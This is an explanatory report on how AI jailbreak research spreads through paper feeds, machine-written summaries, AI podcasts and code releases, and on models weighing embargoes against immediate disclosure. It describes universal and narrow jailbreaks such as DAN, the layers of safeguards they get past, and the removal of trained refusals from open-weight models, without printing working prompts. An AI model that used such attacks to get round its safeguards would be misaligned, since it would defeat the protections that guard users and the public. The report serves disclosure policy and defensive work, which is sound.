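# Automated research summaries, code releases and the spread of AI jailbreaks: what the evidence says about disclosure

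## Jailbreaks, low-skill users and the route from paper to prompt

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets it to do what its safeguards exist to block. University groups, company testers, government institutes and hobbyists all look for jailbreaks, and many publish what they find because companies cannot fix flaws they do not know about and other researchers need the details to build defences. In the mid-2020s, published attacks began to spread through channels that their finders do not control. Software now summarises a paper in a sentence, a ranked feed lists it, a podcast with two synthetic voices discusses it, and a link beside the summary leads to the code. Some people worry that these channels give attacks to people who could never have devised one. Others worry that rules on publication would burden security research and barely slow attackers down.

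### What a jailbreak has to get past

AI companies train their chatbots to refuse requests they consider dangerous. In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Ben Hayum describes a jailbreak as extra text placed around such a request to make the model answer it. The most famous is "Do Anything Now" (DAN), a passage that early ChatGPT users added to their questions and that companies have long since blocked.

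DAN was a universal jailbreak, one that works across many different harmful requests. The same passage worked for questions about hacking, weapons and forbidden sexual content. A narrow jailbreak works for only a few requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes a milder kind, the "minor" jailbreak. Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and a minor jailbreak unlocks only those requests. A US government directive that followed a reported jailbreak took Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and somebody will probably find universal ones too.

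Safeguards come in layers. Training teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, screen requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Access rules limit who may use a model or feature, and monitoring checks past conversations for patterns of abuse. A trick that gets past one layer can fail at the next, so people disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a prompt-based jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that it was not a real one.

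An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, loses most of these layers. Whoever runs a copy can switch off the classifiers and use cheap techniques to remove the trained refusals, and the maker cannot later force a fix on every copy. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models by posing as an attacker, makes this point in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, but the effort required varies greatly. An expert took ten minutes to find and apply an already public flaw in one leading model. For another, released six months later, an expert took more than seven hours and had to develop a new attack. The availability of a published attack explains part of the difference, but the two models also had safeguards of different strength. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer, but has not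 timed this.

### Two kinds of skill

Here, a low-skill user is someone who can copy and run an attack but could not have devised it. The term refers only to skill with AI models, which Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks separates from expertise in the field where the harm would happen. A ready-made prompt is a great help to a trained chemist who cannot jailbreak a model. How much it helps a skilled jailbreaker who cannot tell good chemistry from bad depends on the quality of the model's answers.

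Uplift is how much more a tool or technique lets someone do than they could with the means they already had. Anthropic illustrates the idea with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbroken model that found the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have given an attacker a large uplift. A model that does the same thing today gives an attacker none, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

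Studies usually report a simpler measure, the attack success rate, which is the share of test requests on which an attack gets the blocked behaviour, as scored by a stated judge (often another AI model). The rate depends heavily on the rules of the test, such as the number of attempts allowed. Skilled attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts, according to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. With a single attempt, the rate would be lower. A high success rate also does not show whether the answers were correct or whether a novice could have used them, a limit AISI notes in its own measurements.

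### Five steps from discovery to use

Between a researcher's idea and a stranger's misuse of it lie five steps, each with its own actors and its own demand for skill.

1. Discovery. A researcher, a paid tester or a hobbyist finds the jailbreak. Against a well-defended model this takes expertise and patience. Against a weak one it may take neither: the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a test of more than 60 common jailbreaks, alone and in combination, in which two flagship models held out against everything and two others fell to numerous universal jailbreaks.

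2. Publication. The finder writes the attack up and decides how much to reveal. The skill needed is that of any author, plus some judgment about what a reader could do with the text. CNAS draws a useful line here between publishing a technique, which a reader must still turn into something that works, and publishing the prompt itself.

3. Aggregation. An aggregator is a service or program that collects, ranks, summarises or repackages research made by others. Its operators need no knowledge of attacks, and once the software is running they need not even read the papers.

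4. Packaging. Somebody turns the description into text that anyone can paste or a program that anyone can run. This takes moderate skill, sometimes a lot, but only one person in the world has to have it. The packager may be the original researcher releasing code, an enthusiast on a forum, or a seller. Underground marketplaces already offer pre-packaged AI tools that lower the skill an attack requires, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, though that description covers more than jailbreaks.

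5. Use. The low-skill user pastes the text or runs the program. They need access to a model that is still vulnerable, and enough knowledge of the subject to act on what comes back.

Real jailbreaks often skip steps or take them out of order. A prompt posted on social media is discovered, published and packaged in one step, without a paper. Users shared DAN before academics studied it. The diffusion lag is the time between an attack's first appearance in one place and its arrival in another, or its use by a new group. A short lag from paper to forum would be consistent with the concern about aggregators, while a lag from forum to paper would mean that researchers were late to the attack.

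### What happens to a paper on the way

The best-known paper feed in AI is Daily Papers, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, datasets and code. Researchers can submit a paper up to 14 days after it first appears online, readers vote it up or down the ranking, and an account on X promotes the most popular papers, according to Hugging Face's *How we OCR'ed 30,000 papers using Codex, open OCR models and Jobs* (2026). Subscribers get the list by email every weekday. Most entries include a summary written by software. In Hugging Face's feed data from August 2026, a typical entry, on AI agents navigating a replica of Hong Kong, has a 32-word summary of an abstract of some 230 words. A summary that short can convey that an attack exists and roughly how well it works, but hardly anything about how to run it. However, the same entry often links to the code, so the practical detail is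 one click away. Papers with Code, an older index that matched papers to their programs, now redirects to the feed's page of trending papers, according to Hugging Face's guide to the service (2025).

Since September 2024, Google's NotebookLM has turned any uploaded document into a podcast-style chat between two synthetic hosts. Rettberg (2025), in *AI-generated podcasts*, shows that the chat follows a fixed template whatever the document is; even a blank page produced lively episodes. The model also adds material of its own. Dutta, Dhamecha and Shivaswamy (2026), in *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents*, had models write podcast scripts from about 1,500 documents and scored each turn of the conversation from 1 to 5 for how far the source supported it. The best model, GPT-4o, averaged 3.89, with GPT-4o also as the judge. Newer models may well do better. But a listener cannot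 copy a prompt out of an audio file, and many attacks depend on exact wording or code. A podcast can still reach people who would never open the paper. Abbasi and Aqrawi, in *AI Safety Paper Digest*, pitch their machine-made episodes to both experts and the "just AI-curious". Some aggregators also draw on others. Liang and Wang, in *Daily Paper Cast*, pick papers from the top of the Hugging Face ranking and have AI write and voice an episode on each, with a median length of 23 minutes.

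A paper explains an attack in general terms and leaves out much of what a reader would need to repeat it, such as the full prompts, the settings and the script that scores the answers. A code release can supply all of that in a form that runs, so someone who can install a program and pay for access to a model may get the result without following the paper's argument. The same code lets a company test its safeguards against the attack and lets other groups check the published success rate. Because the code is written for particular versions of particular models, it can stop working once a company fixes the weakness, but a fix does not change the copies of open-weight models that people already have.

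A chatbot with web search is also an aggregator, perhaps the least visible one. It answers a question by drawing on several papers that the user may never have heard of. Hugging Face has added a "chat with paper" function to its paper pages, and it lets AI assistants fetch a paper's text and the address of the linked code, according to instructions listed on skills.sh. With coding assistants, aggregation and packaging are harder to tell apart. The assistant described in the Hugging Face post followed instructions in plain English to write and run a program that converted about 27,000 papers into readable text. That task was harmless and used well-documented tools. An attack paper is a harder case because it may omit crucial details and the assistant has its own safeguards.

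### Four ways to handle a discovered flaw

Someone who finds a jailbreak has roughly four choices. Full disclosure means publishing the flaw in usable detail without waiting for a fix. Coordinated disclosure means telling the affected companies privately first, then publishing after a fix or an agreed delay, called an embargo. The finder can also report the flaw under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that bars them from talking about it, sometimes permanently. Or they can withhold the working details from the public altogether.

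Coordinated disclosure comes from ordinary software security. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center in the United States has taken in reports of flaws, arranged fixes among the affected companies and published advisories afterwards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that embargoes under this system lasted a few months, and that the finder could still warn other affected parties in the meantime. They complain that AI companies have replaced this system with NDAs, usually through bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Given a choice between a bounty that requires silence and nothing, many jailbreakers post their findings on X. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find and report jailbreaks themselves, so they have a stake in this dispute, but the contract terms they quote are the companies' own.

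Some people who find jailbreaks also don't report them because they fear being punished or sued. Probing a model for harmful answers usually breaks its terms of use, so reporting a jailbreak can mean admitting to a violation. A safe harbour, a promise not to punish or sue researchers who test a system in good faith, removes that fear when it clearly covers jailbreaks, but safe harbours often don't.

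In practice people mix the four. The *AI Security Leaderboard* went to the AI companies in full before release. The published version gives the overall results without the operational details, and the full text is available on request to governments, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers. How long this secrecy lasts depends on how soon someone else finds the same flaw independently. An embargo is useful only if a fix arrives before it ends. Open-weight models may have no fix to wait for, and Anthropic says software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

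### Three questions that run together

People who argue about the spread of jailbreak research tend to conflate three claims: that aggregation widens the audience for attack research, that the wider audience misuses it, and that disclosure rules would change either the size of that audience or the misuse. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

Subscriber counts, votes and downloads help measure the size of the audience, but they provide almost no evidence of misuse, because the extra readers may be students, engineers or the people who maintain the safeguards. Evidence of misuse has to come from sources such as forums, chat logs or criminal cases. Even catching a criminal with a working jailbreak proves little about aggregators unless someone can trace where the prompt came from, since the criminal may have got it from a friend or from a forum where it appeared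 before any paper published it.

The effect of disclosure rules depends on who would follow them. A conference or university can ask its researchers to observe an embargo, but it has no authority over anonymous hobbyists. If hobbyists supply most of the prompts that low-skill users paste, researchers could follow the rule fully without reducing misuse. The rule could still matter a good deal in a narrower case, where the attack is hard to find, works on many requests, and would otherwise be released with code that anyone can run.

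## Models of when publishing an attack helps attackers or defenders

Publishing a jailbreak gives attackers and defenders the same text, but it usually helps one side more. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have proposed several theories about which side benefits more. Most of this work concerns software flaws or dangerous science in general, so it needs some adjustment to apply to jailbreaks. The theories differ mainly on how likely attackers are to find a flaw without help and how well defenders can fix it once they know about it.

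### Harm from true information

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, so a summary that garbles an attack so badly that it doesn't work would not count.

Three of Bostrom's categories of information hazard describe how a paper on jailbreaks could help an attacker. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus or, in this case, the full text of a jailbreak or code that runs it. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a potent idea that is already public. An adversary has to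 search through countless ways to do harm to find the best one, and anyone who points out the most promising options shortens that search.

Aggregators mostly create attention hazards. A ranked feed or a short summary can show readers which of many attack papers is worth opening, even if it adds no details to the paper itself. An aggregator can therefore add risk even when the paper is already public. The effect is probably weaker for low-skill users, who gain little from finding the right paper unless it comes with something they can run.

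In many cases, Bostrom thinks the best response to hazardous information is to do nothing, since the benefits of information may far outweigh its harms. Clumsy attempts to suppress it often backfire, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Insiders also gain status and power from secrets, which gives them a reason to exaggerate the need for secrecy. *Information Hazards* catalogues possible harms but does not estimate how common or serious they are. Choosing between publication and an embargo requires some way of comparing the harms of each.

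### A deadline for the fix

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models disclosure for ordinary software. The model has a coordinator acting in the public interest, such as the CERT Coordination Center, and a vendor, the company that makes the software. The coordinator learns of a flaw and decides how long to keep it secret. The vendor decides when to release a fix, and prefers to wait because a rushed fix costs more and customers bear much of the loss from attacks. Attackers may find the flaw independently, and the chance that they have done so grows each day.

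In this model, the coordinator's best policy is to set a deadline for publication that is shorter than the vendor would like. Publishing at once lets attackers use the flaw before customers have any protection, while never publishing gives the vendor little reason to hurry and leaves customers exposed to anyone who rediscovers the flaw. The result still holds when Arora and colleagues include customers who never install the fix. According to Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, they also recommended longer delays for new products in a 2004 version of their paper, because attackers do not yet know those products well.

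Assuming a single vendor is a serious simplification for AI, where one trick can work on models from several companies. Ozment also describes a 2005 model by Hasan Cavusoglu, Huseyin Cavusoglu and Srinivasan Raghunathan, who found that when a flaw affects several vendors, no disclosure policy can guarantee that all of them will fix it. In their model, the best deadline also depends on how hard the flaw is to fix, how dangerous it is and what kind of users it affects. Ending an embargo on a shared jailbreak when the fastest company is ready would leave users of slower companies exposed, but an embargo that waits for the slowest company might never end.

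Software researchers settled on a norm of waiting 90 days, sometimes extended by 30, before publishing a flaw. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, give three conditions for such a delay to work. Attackers must not already know about the flaw. The vendor must be able to fix it before anyone rediscovers it. And most users must be able to install the fix before attackers can work backwards from it to the flaw. Landolt and colleagues argue that AI agents now make all three conditions harder to meet, because many people can use them to find the same flaw cheaply, and working backwards from a fix now takes hours instead of days or weeks.

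The last condition is easier to meet when the jailbreak targets a model that runs on a company's own servers. The company can change its safeguards for all users at once, and outsiders have no patch file to compare with the old version. They can only send prompts and see which ones have stopped working.

Landolt and colleagues also model the release of AI systems that help with both attack and defence. An AI company first decides who gets its new model and when, and then an attacker and a defender race to exploit or repair a set of software flaws. The defender has more to do, because it must find the flaw, write, test and ship a fix, and then wait for users to install it. In this game, giving both sides the new model at the same time does not help the defender and can hurt, but giving it to the defender first does help. The estimates of each side's abilities came from a panel of language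 models, so the size of the benefit is much less certain than the logic behind it. The same logic supports giving companies and established researchers the details of a jailbreak before anyone else, as the publishers of the *AI Security Leaderboard* did.

### Whether anyone else would find it

Arora and colleagues assume that attackers may well rediscover a flaw. *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, which Rescorla first presented in 2004 and published in a journal in 2005, questions that assumption and reaches a much less favorable conclusion about disclosure.

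Suppose a researcher is the first person to find a flaw. If the researcher tells the vendor, the vendor announces the flaw together with a fix. Attackers read the announcement too, and many users are slow to install fixes, so some attacks follow. Call their cost P, for public. If the researcher stays silent, there are two possible outcomes. Perhaps nobody else ever finds the flaw, and it costs nothing. Or criminals find it, with probability q, and use it privately for a while at a cost of S, for secret. Eventually a victim notices, the vendor announces the flaw and the public cost P follows as before. Disclosure reduces the expected cost of attacks only if

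q × (S + P) > P.

This is a demanding test. If the secret attacks would do a quarter as much damage as the public ones, q must be above 80% for disclosure to be worthwhile.

Several of Rescorla's assumptions favour disclosure, such as that everyone who rediscovers a flaw is a criminal. But Rescorla also assumes that people find flaws in random order, which counts strongly against disclosure, because two people will rarely find the same flaw if the pool is large. The data on software flaws gave only weak evidence that the pool was shrinking. Even if criminals eventually found every flaw, silence would postpone the damage, and most people prefer a loss later to the same loss now. If future losses are discounted at 3% a year, disclosure is worthwhile only if discovery by criminals does at least 12% more damage than discovery by a well-meaning researcher. At a discount rate of 12% a year, it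 has to do 52% more. Rescorla doubts that the gap is this large, because criminals who use a secret flaw widely tend to reveal it.

Ozment replied in 2005 that discovery is far from random, because researchers use similar tools, concentrate on the same critical parts of a program, and look for more examples once somebody publishes a new type of flaw. In Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002–2004, at least about 8% of the flaws credited to outside finders had a second independent finder before the fix came out. That is far below the 80% in the example above, but it includes only people who reported to Microsoft before a fix. Ozment shows that Rescorla was wrong to treat rediscovery as negligible, which gives some support to Arora and colleagues' case for a deadline, but he does not show that disclosure passes Rescorla's test.

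Ozment's reasons also apply to jailbreaks. Jailbreakers test the same few flagship models and try variations on tricks that have worked before, so a variation is probably more likely to be rediscovered than a new method. AI tools may make rediscovery more likely for both. *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel's maintainers have ended embargoes for bugs found with AI, because other people find the same bugs so fast that secrecy only delays the fix. The change is part of a new reporting guide for version 7.4, according to *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026).

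A model in *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* supports the same conclusion. In it, disclosure can be the best policy only if hackers can search for new flaws with little effort. Such hackers would attack anyway, so announcing a flaw helps them little. When searching is hard, the announcement gives them a flaw that might not have been worth the effort to find. Applied to jailbreaks, this supports openness about tricks that any enthusiast could stumble on, and more caution about those that took experts weeks to find.

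Rescorla limits the argument to routine publication of new flaws of a known type. Research on new types of flaw, or on defences, may still be worthwhile. The calculation also changes if the vendor can fix a flaw without revealing it. This is generally impossible for open-source software and uncertain for other programs, because attackers can study the patch, but an AI company can often fix a model on its own servers this way. If the finder tells only the company, most of the public cost P disappears, but other companies with the same weakness never hear of it and researchers cannot build on the finding. Rescorla's formula has no term for either loss.

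### Why AI research may differ from software

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text-writing model called GPT-2 but held back the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. The company called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that holding back the original was futile, and one of them objected that disclosure delays in computer security were often only about a month. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) warned that AI researchers were borrowing conclusions from computer security that might not hold in their own field.

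They proposed working through the factors that decide who gains from a publication. On the attackers' side, these are:

- whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing of it from other attackers
- whether they will read and understand the research, which depends partly on how much it reveals, through what channel and in what form
- how much more money, equipment and know-how they would need before they could use it
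- whether they can turn defensive knowledge to attack, for instance by studying a detection system in order to evade it

Defenders also differ in what they already know and what they are able to apply. For them, three further factors matter:

- how many more people will work on a solution after publication
- whether a good solution exists, or the weakness is part of the system's foundations
- how hard it is to spread the solution, which may mean changing one website or persuading a large population to change its behaviour

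Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately exclude the argument, common among researchers, that publishing does no harm because another group would soon publish the same thing. Every group in a field could say this, so Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to adopt.

Most of these factors favor publishing software flaws. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves. The case for publishing flaws in locks is much weaker. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. There was no simple and complete remedy short of replacing the system, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

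Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to be more like the locks, because AI misuse often exploits the way people deal with each other. In one case, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. This worked because people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that nobody can patch. Software that detects fake voices would be of limited help, since attackers can train their systems to evade it and companies might have to monitor ordinary calls to use it. Defenders may also need publication less in AI, because large technology companies employ many AI researchers who could make the same discovery themselves, while few attackers could. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They considered only security, not other benefits of publishing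 such as scientific progress and outside scrutiny of AI companies.

Jailbreaks fall somewhere between the two cases. A jailbreak resembles a software flaw in that it exploits a computer system that a company can change centrally, as the owner of a website can. But a company may block one wording of an attack without removing the underlying weakness, and it can't change open-weight models that people have already downloaded. The balance could easily favour publishing a narrow jailbreak that a company can block within a day and withholding a universal one that exploits something basic about how models learn to refuse.

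Publication makes the most difference to people who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it, a group Shevlane and Dafoe place in the "Goldilocks zone". This zone includes low-skill users, but how little skill they need depends on what the researcher releases. A scientific insight mainly helps people who were already close to finding it, while ready-made attack code extends the zone to people with very little expertise. Withholding the code therefore prevents many low-skill users from using the attack, but it may not do so for long, because a paper without practical tools often prompts other people to build them.

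### Counting the days of exposure

A simple model that includes that delay compares immediate publication with an embargo. It counts the expected number of days on which low-skill users have a jailbreak that the company has not yet fixed.

Under immediate publication, the company learns of the jailbreak on day 0 and fixes it after F days. Low-skill users get it after the diffusion lag of L days. They hold a working jailbreak for the time between, or for no time at all if the fix arrives first:

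days exposed = max(0, F − L).

An embargo lasts T days, and the company uses all of them to prepare its fix. Low-skill users get the jailbreak early only if somebody else rediscovers it. Suppose that this happens at a steady rate of r per day and that the second finder shares the jailbreak immediately. The chance that it is out by day t is then 1 − e^(−rt). Adding up this chance over the whole embargo gives

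expected days exposed = T − (1 − e^(−rT))/r.

Suppose F is 20 days, T is 60 days and r is 1/200, so rediscovery takes 200 days on average. The chance of rediscovery during the embargo is then about 26%, and the embargo results in an average of about 8.2 days of exposure. Immediate publication results in no exposure if the lag is 23 days, because the fix arrives three days before the low-skill users do, but 18 days of exposure if the lag is 2 days. It is the better policy only when the lag is longer than about 12 days. Faster aggregation could therefore make immediate publication the worse policy, even if the attack and the company's speed stay the same.

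All these numbers are illustrative except the 23-day lag, which was measured on 2023 data. The table includes two variations on the example.

| Diffusion lag (L) | Average wait for rediscovery (1/r) | Embargo (T) | Days exposed, immediate publication | Days exposed, embargo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 days | 200 days | 60 days | 0 | 8.2 |
| 12 days | 200 days | 60 days | 8 | 8.2 |
| 2 days | 200 days | 60 days | 18 | 8.2 |
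| 2 days | 50 days | 60 days | 18 | 25.1 |
| 2 days | 200 days | 20 days | 18 | 1.0 |

In the fourth row, rediscovery takes 50 days on average, and the embargo is the worse choice even though the lag is short. Whenever the average is below about 69 days, immediate publication is better at any lag, which matches the Linux maintainers' reasoning.

The last row changes an assumption that favours immediate publication. The main example gives the company 20 days to fix a public jailbreak and 60 days to fix a secret one, because it assumes that publicity makes companies hurry. If the company works just as fast in secret, a 20-day embargo is only one day worse than immediate publication. Much of the case for immediate publication in this model depends on how companies respond to pressure. The model also puts the embargo at a disadvantage by assuming that a second finder shares the jailbreak immediately.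 If the usual lag applied after rediscovery too, the flip in the main example would come at about 15 days.

Aggregators may also speed up the fix, because a company's security staff read feeds and summaries too. Under immediate publication, exposure depends only on the difference between F and L, so it would not change if aggregation shortened both by the same number of days. But aggregation may shorten F by less than L, since the company may hear of the attack from its authors on the first day and then spend most of F writing and testing a fix.

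The model leaves out flaws that the company cannot fix. Once a jailbreak that exploits such a flaw reaches low-skill users, they can use it indefinitely, and an embargo only delays when they get it. The same is true for downloaded copies of open-weight models. If a fix is partial, blocking the published prompt but not small variations of it, exposure continues past day F, perhaps among the somewhat more skilled users who can make those variations.

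The model also leaves out the defensive value of publication, which can help other companies protect their models and researchers develop better safeguards. An embargo delays those benefits by 60 days in the main example. A large enough benefit could justify immediate publication even with a lag of 2 days. However, the count also excludes skilled attackers, who can use a published jailbreak from the first day.

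The number of days a jailbreak stays usable is also a crude measure of harm, because it leaves out how many people are using it. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models software flaws whose existing attackers draw in new ones until the flaw is patched. If jailbreaks spread like this, the eighteenth day of exposure could be far worse than the first, and one long exposure would do more damage than several short ones of the same total length. The time to a fix may not be constant either. In *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026), flaws wait in a queue for a limited repair staff, and faster discovery protects people only if repairs keep up. A company that received hundreds of jailbreak reports at once might need much longer than 20 days to fix each one, whether or not the finders had published them.

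## Measurements of paper feeds, AI-made podcasts and code releases

Aggregators can shorten the diffusion lag only if people notice what they share and act on it. Researchers have measured citations of papers shared by popular accounts, votes on ranked feeds, errors in machine-written summaries and podcasts, and reactions to released code, but not what readers do with an attack. No known study links a paper feed, a machine-written summary or an AI-made podcast to a case of misuse, and the audiences in existing studies are mostly researchers, students and programmers. The studies still help estimate how quickly an attack paper could spread through each channel and how much of the attack would reach readers intact.

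### The volume of new papers

Many AI researchers post their papers on arXiv, a free server, without waiting for peer review. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that the server received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris, who writes for arXiv, attributes part of the growth to AI tools that speed up research. Since October 1, 2026, each person may submit at most two new papers a month, a limit that Boboris calls a stopgap. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that the server still received about 42,000 papers that month. The cap is meant to protect moderators from overload and has little bearing on jailbreaks, since a researcher with one attack to publish would not reach it.

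Much of this volume is in physics, mathematics and other subjects. *GitScholar* (Guandalino, Müller and colleagues, 2026) counts about 258,000 new papers between June 2024 and June 2025, before the latest surge. Of these, 94,525 were in the server's four main AI categories, or about 260 a day. Nobody can read that many, so the growth makes a typical attack paper harder to find by chance and gives more influence to whoever picks out the few papers that people do read.

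### How ranked feeds select papers

Hugging Face's Daily Papers feed lists only 2–3% of the papers arXiv receives. *Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed the feed for 35 months, from May 2023 to April 2026, and collected 13,388 papers, about 19 per weekday. If nearly all of them were about AI, the feed listed about 5–8% of AI papers. Most attack papers therefore probably never appear on it, unless the people who submit papers to the feed strongly prefer attacks to other topics.

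A place on the feed does not guarantee much attention either. The median paper received 13 votes, a tenth of the papers received more than about 52, and the most popular one received 664. Many people presumably read without voting, so votes understate the audience, but they show that attention was uneven. Papers that combined unusual topics got about twice as many votes as conventional ones. If that pattern holds for jailbreak papers, one on a new kind of attack would get more votes than one on a variation of an old attack, even if the old attack were more dangerous. Du and colleagues did not compare these papers with similar ones that missed the feed, so their data cannot show how many readers a listing adds.

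*KnowMe Paper Radar* (2026) describes a tool that ranks papers by relevance to a topic and by other signs of promise, such as who wrote them. Switching from relevance alone to the full score replaced about 48% of the papers in the top fifty. The change was largest at the top of the list, where readers start. An operator could probably make attack papers much less prominent by adjusting the ranking formula, without removing any.

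Feeds personalized to one reader are even more selective. *MapHub* (2026) scores each day's new papers for their relevance to a particular researcher or group. In a test on 45 astronomy papers and 10 AI papers, the tool's makers rated the papers without seeing the scores. They estimated that someone who read only the papers above the tool's cutoff would read 4–9% of the daily list, and that over 90% of those papers would be in that person's top 15%. The raters were few and were judging their own product. If the result holds up, such tools will spare researchers who follow attacks professionally most of the irrelevant papers, but will also leave out many papers that would have interested them.

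### What a post from a popular account adds

The best evidence on the promotion of AI papers comes from a study of two X accounts, AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, that share new papers every day. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position: AI/ML Influencers Have a Place in the Academic Process*, collected the papers that the two accounts had shared between December 2018 and October 2023. They paired each paper with one that neither account had shared, from the same year and the same conference or journal, on a similar topic and with similarly prominent authors. The shared papers had more citations, with a median of 24 for AK's papers against 14 for their matches, and 31 for Komatsuzaki's against 12.

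The two account holders may pick papers that would have done well anyway. Weissburg and colleagues compared the scores that conference reviewers had given to 939 of the pairs and found no significant difference between shared and unshared papers. They first estimated that sharing raised a paper's chance of landing in the more-cited half by 19 percentage points. After they corrected for the reviewers' scores, the effect was smaller but still distinguishable from zero. The correction accounts only for qualities that reviewers reward. A paper with a striking demonstration or a fashionable topic may attract both an influencer and later citations without impressing a reviewer, and a paper about jailbreaking a famous chatbot has both features.

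Choosing at random which papers to promote removes this problem. Branch, Cȏté and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*, ran such an experiment in the life sciences. Eleven scientists with about 15,000 followers on average each took one journal. Every month a random draw picked one new article from it for the scientist to post about and four to leave alone. Two medical trials, *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing* and *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles*, compared articles promoted on X with articles that were not. In all three experiments the effect on citations was too small to distinguish from chance.

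| Study | Promoted and comparison papers | Who chose the promoted papers | Effect on readership | Effect on citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weissburg and colleagues, AI | 6,890 and 955 papers, each with a matched partner | The account holders | Not measured | Medians 24 against 14, and 31 against 12 |
| Branch and colleagues, life sciences | 110 and 440 | Random draw | 3.9 times the downloads on the first day (five journals) | 7–12% higher after three years, not significant |
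| *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing* | 89 and 88 | Random draw | 256 against 261 downloads after two years | 5.4 against 7.1 after two years, not significant |
| *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles*, medicine | 80 and 82 | Random draw | 6 against 8 readers (median) on Mendeley, a reference manager | Median of 1 in both groups after about a year |

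These trials probably understate the effect in AI. AI researchers use X more than most scientists, and AK and Komatsuzaki have far more followers than the accounts in the trials. Heavier promotion may also work better. Branch and colleagues mention an earlier trial in which a headache journal promoted 24 papers through press releases, graphics, Reddit, YouTube, Wikipedia and other channels. Those papers gained 11–19% more citations than 24 unpromoted ones, depending on the database. The two AI accounts probably do bring papers extra readers, though fewer than the raw gap in citations suggests.

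Downloads are a better measure of the spread of attacks than citations, because low-skill users do not write papers and so never cite them. The life-science posts averaged 2,973 views and 18 clicks through to the article, so most people who saw a post saw only the post. On the second day, the promoted articles still had 2.6 times as many downloads as the others, but after that the difference was no longer consistent across journals.

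Popular accounts also share papers quickly. Half of the AI papers appeared on one of the two feeds within 24 hours of their release, and 95% within a week. For papers shared this way, aggregation takes about a day, so any longer diffusion lag must come from the later steps, when somebody packages the attack and others start to use it. The extra readers a post brings also arrive early, so if a company needs 20 days to fix a published jailbreak, as in the worked example of the exposure model, nearly all of them will see the paper while the attack still works.

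### What summaries keep and what they distort

A summary could help an attacker by passing on usable detail or merely by announcing that an attack exists. Tests of summary accuracy provide only indirect evidence about this because they use ordinary scientific texts. The largest, *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), compared 4,900 summaries from ten language models with the originals, which were 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles.

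Peters and Chin-Yee looked for conclusions that became broader when research was summarized. A summary could drop a quantity ("most patients in the trial" becoming "patients"), state a past result as a general truth in the present tense, or turn a finding into a recommendation. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. When the model was instructed to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the machine summaries as in summaries that experts wrote for a medical digest.

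The models differed a great deal. Claude models stayed closest to the originals, and three of the newer systems, ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 70B and DeepSeek, strayed furthest. Minimizing the randomness of a model's output cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. The newest models in the test date from early 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. But the newer models in the sample did worse than the older ones, so the problem may not have gone away.

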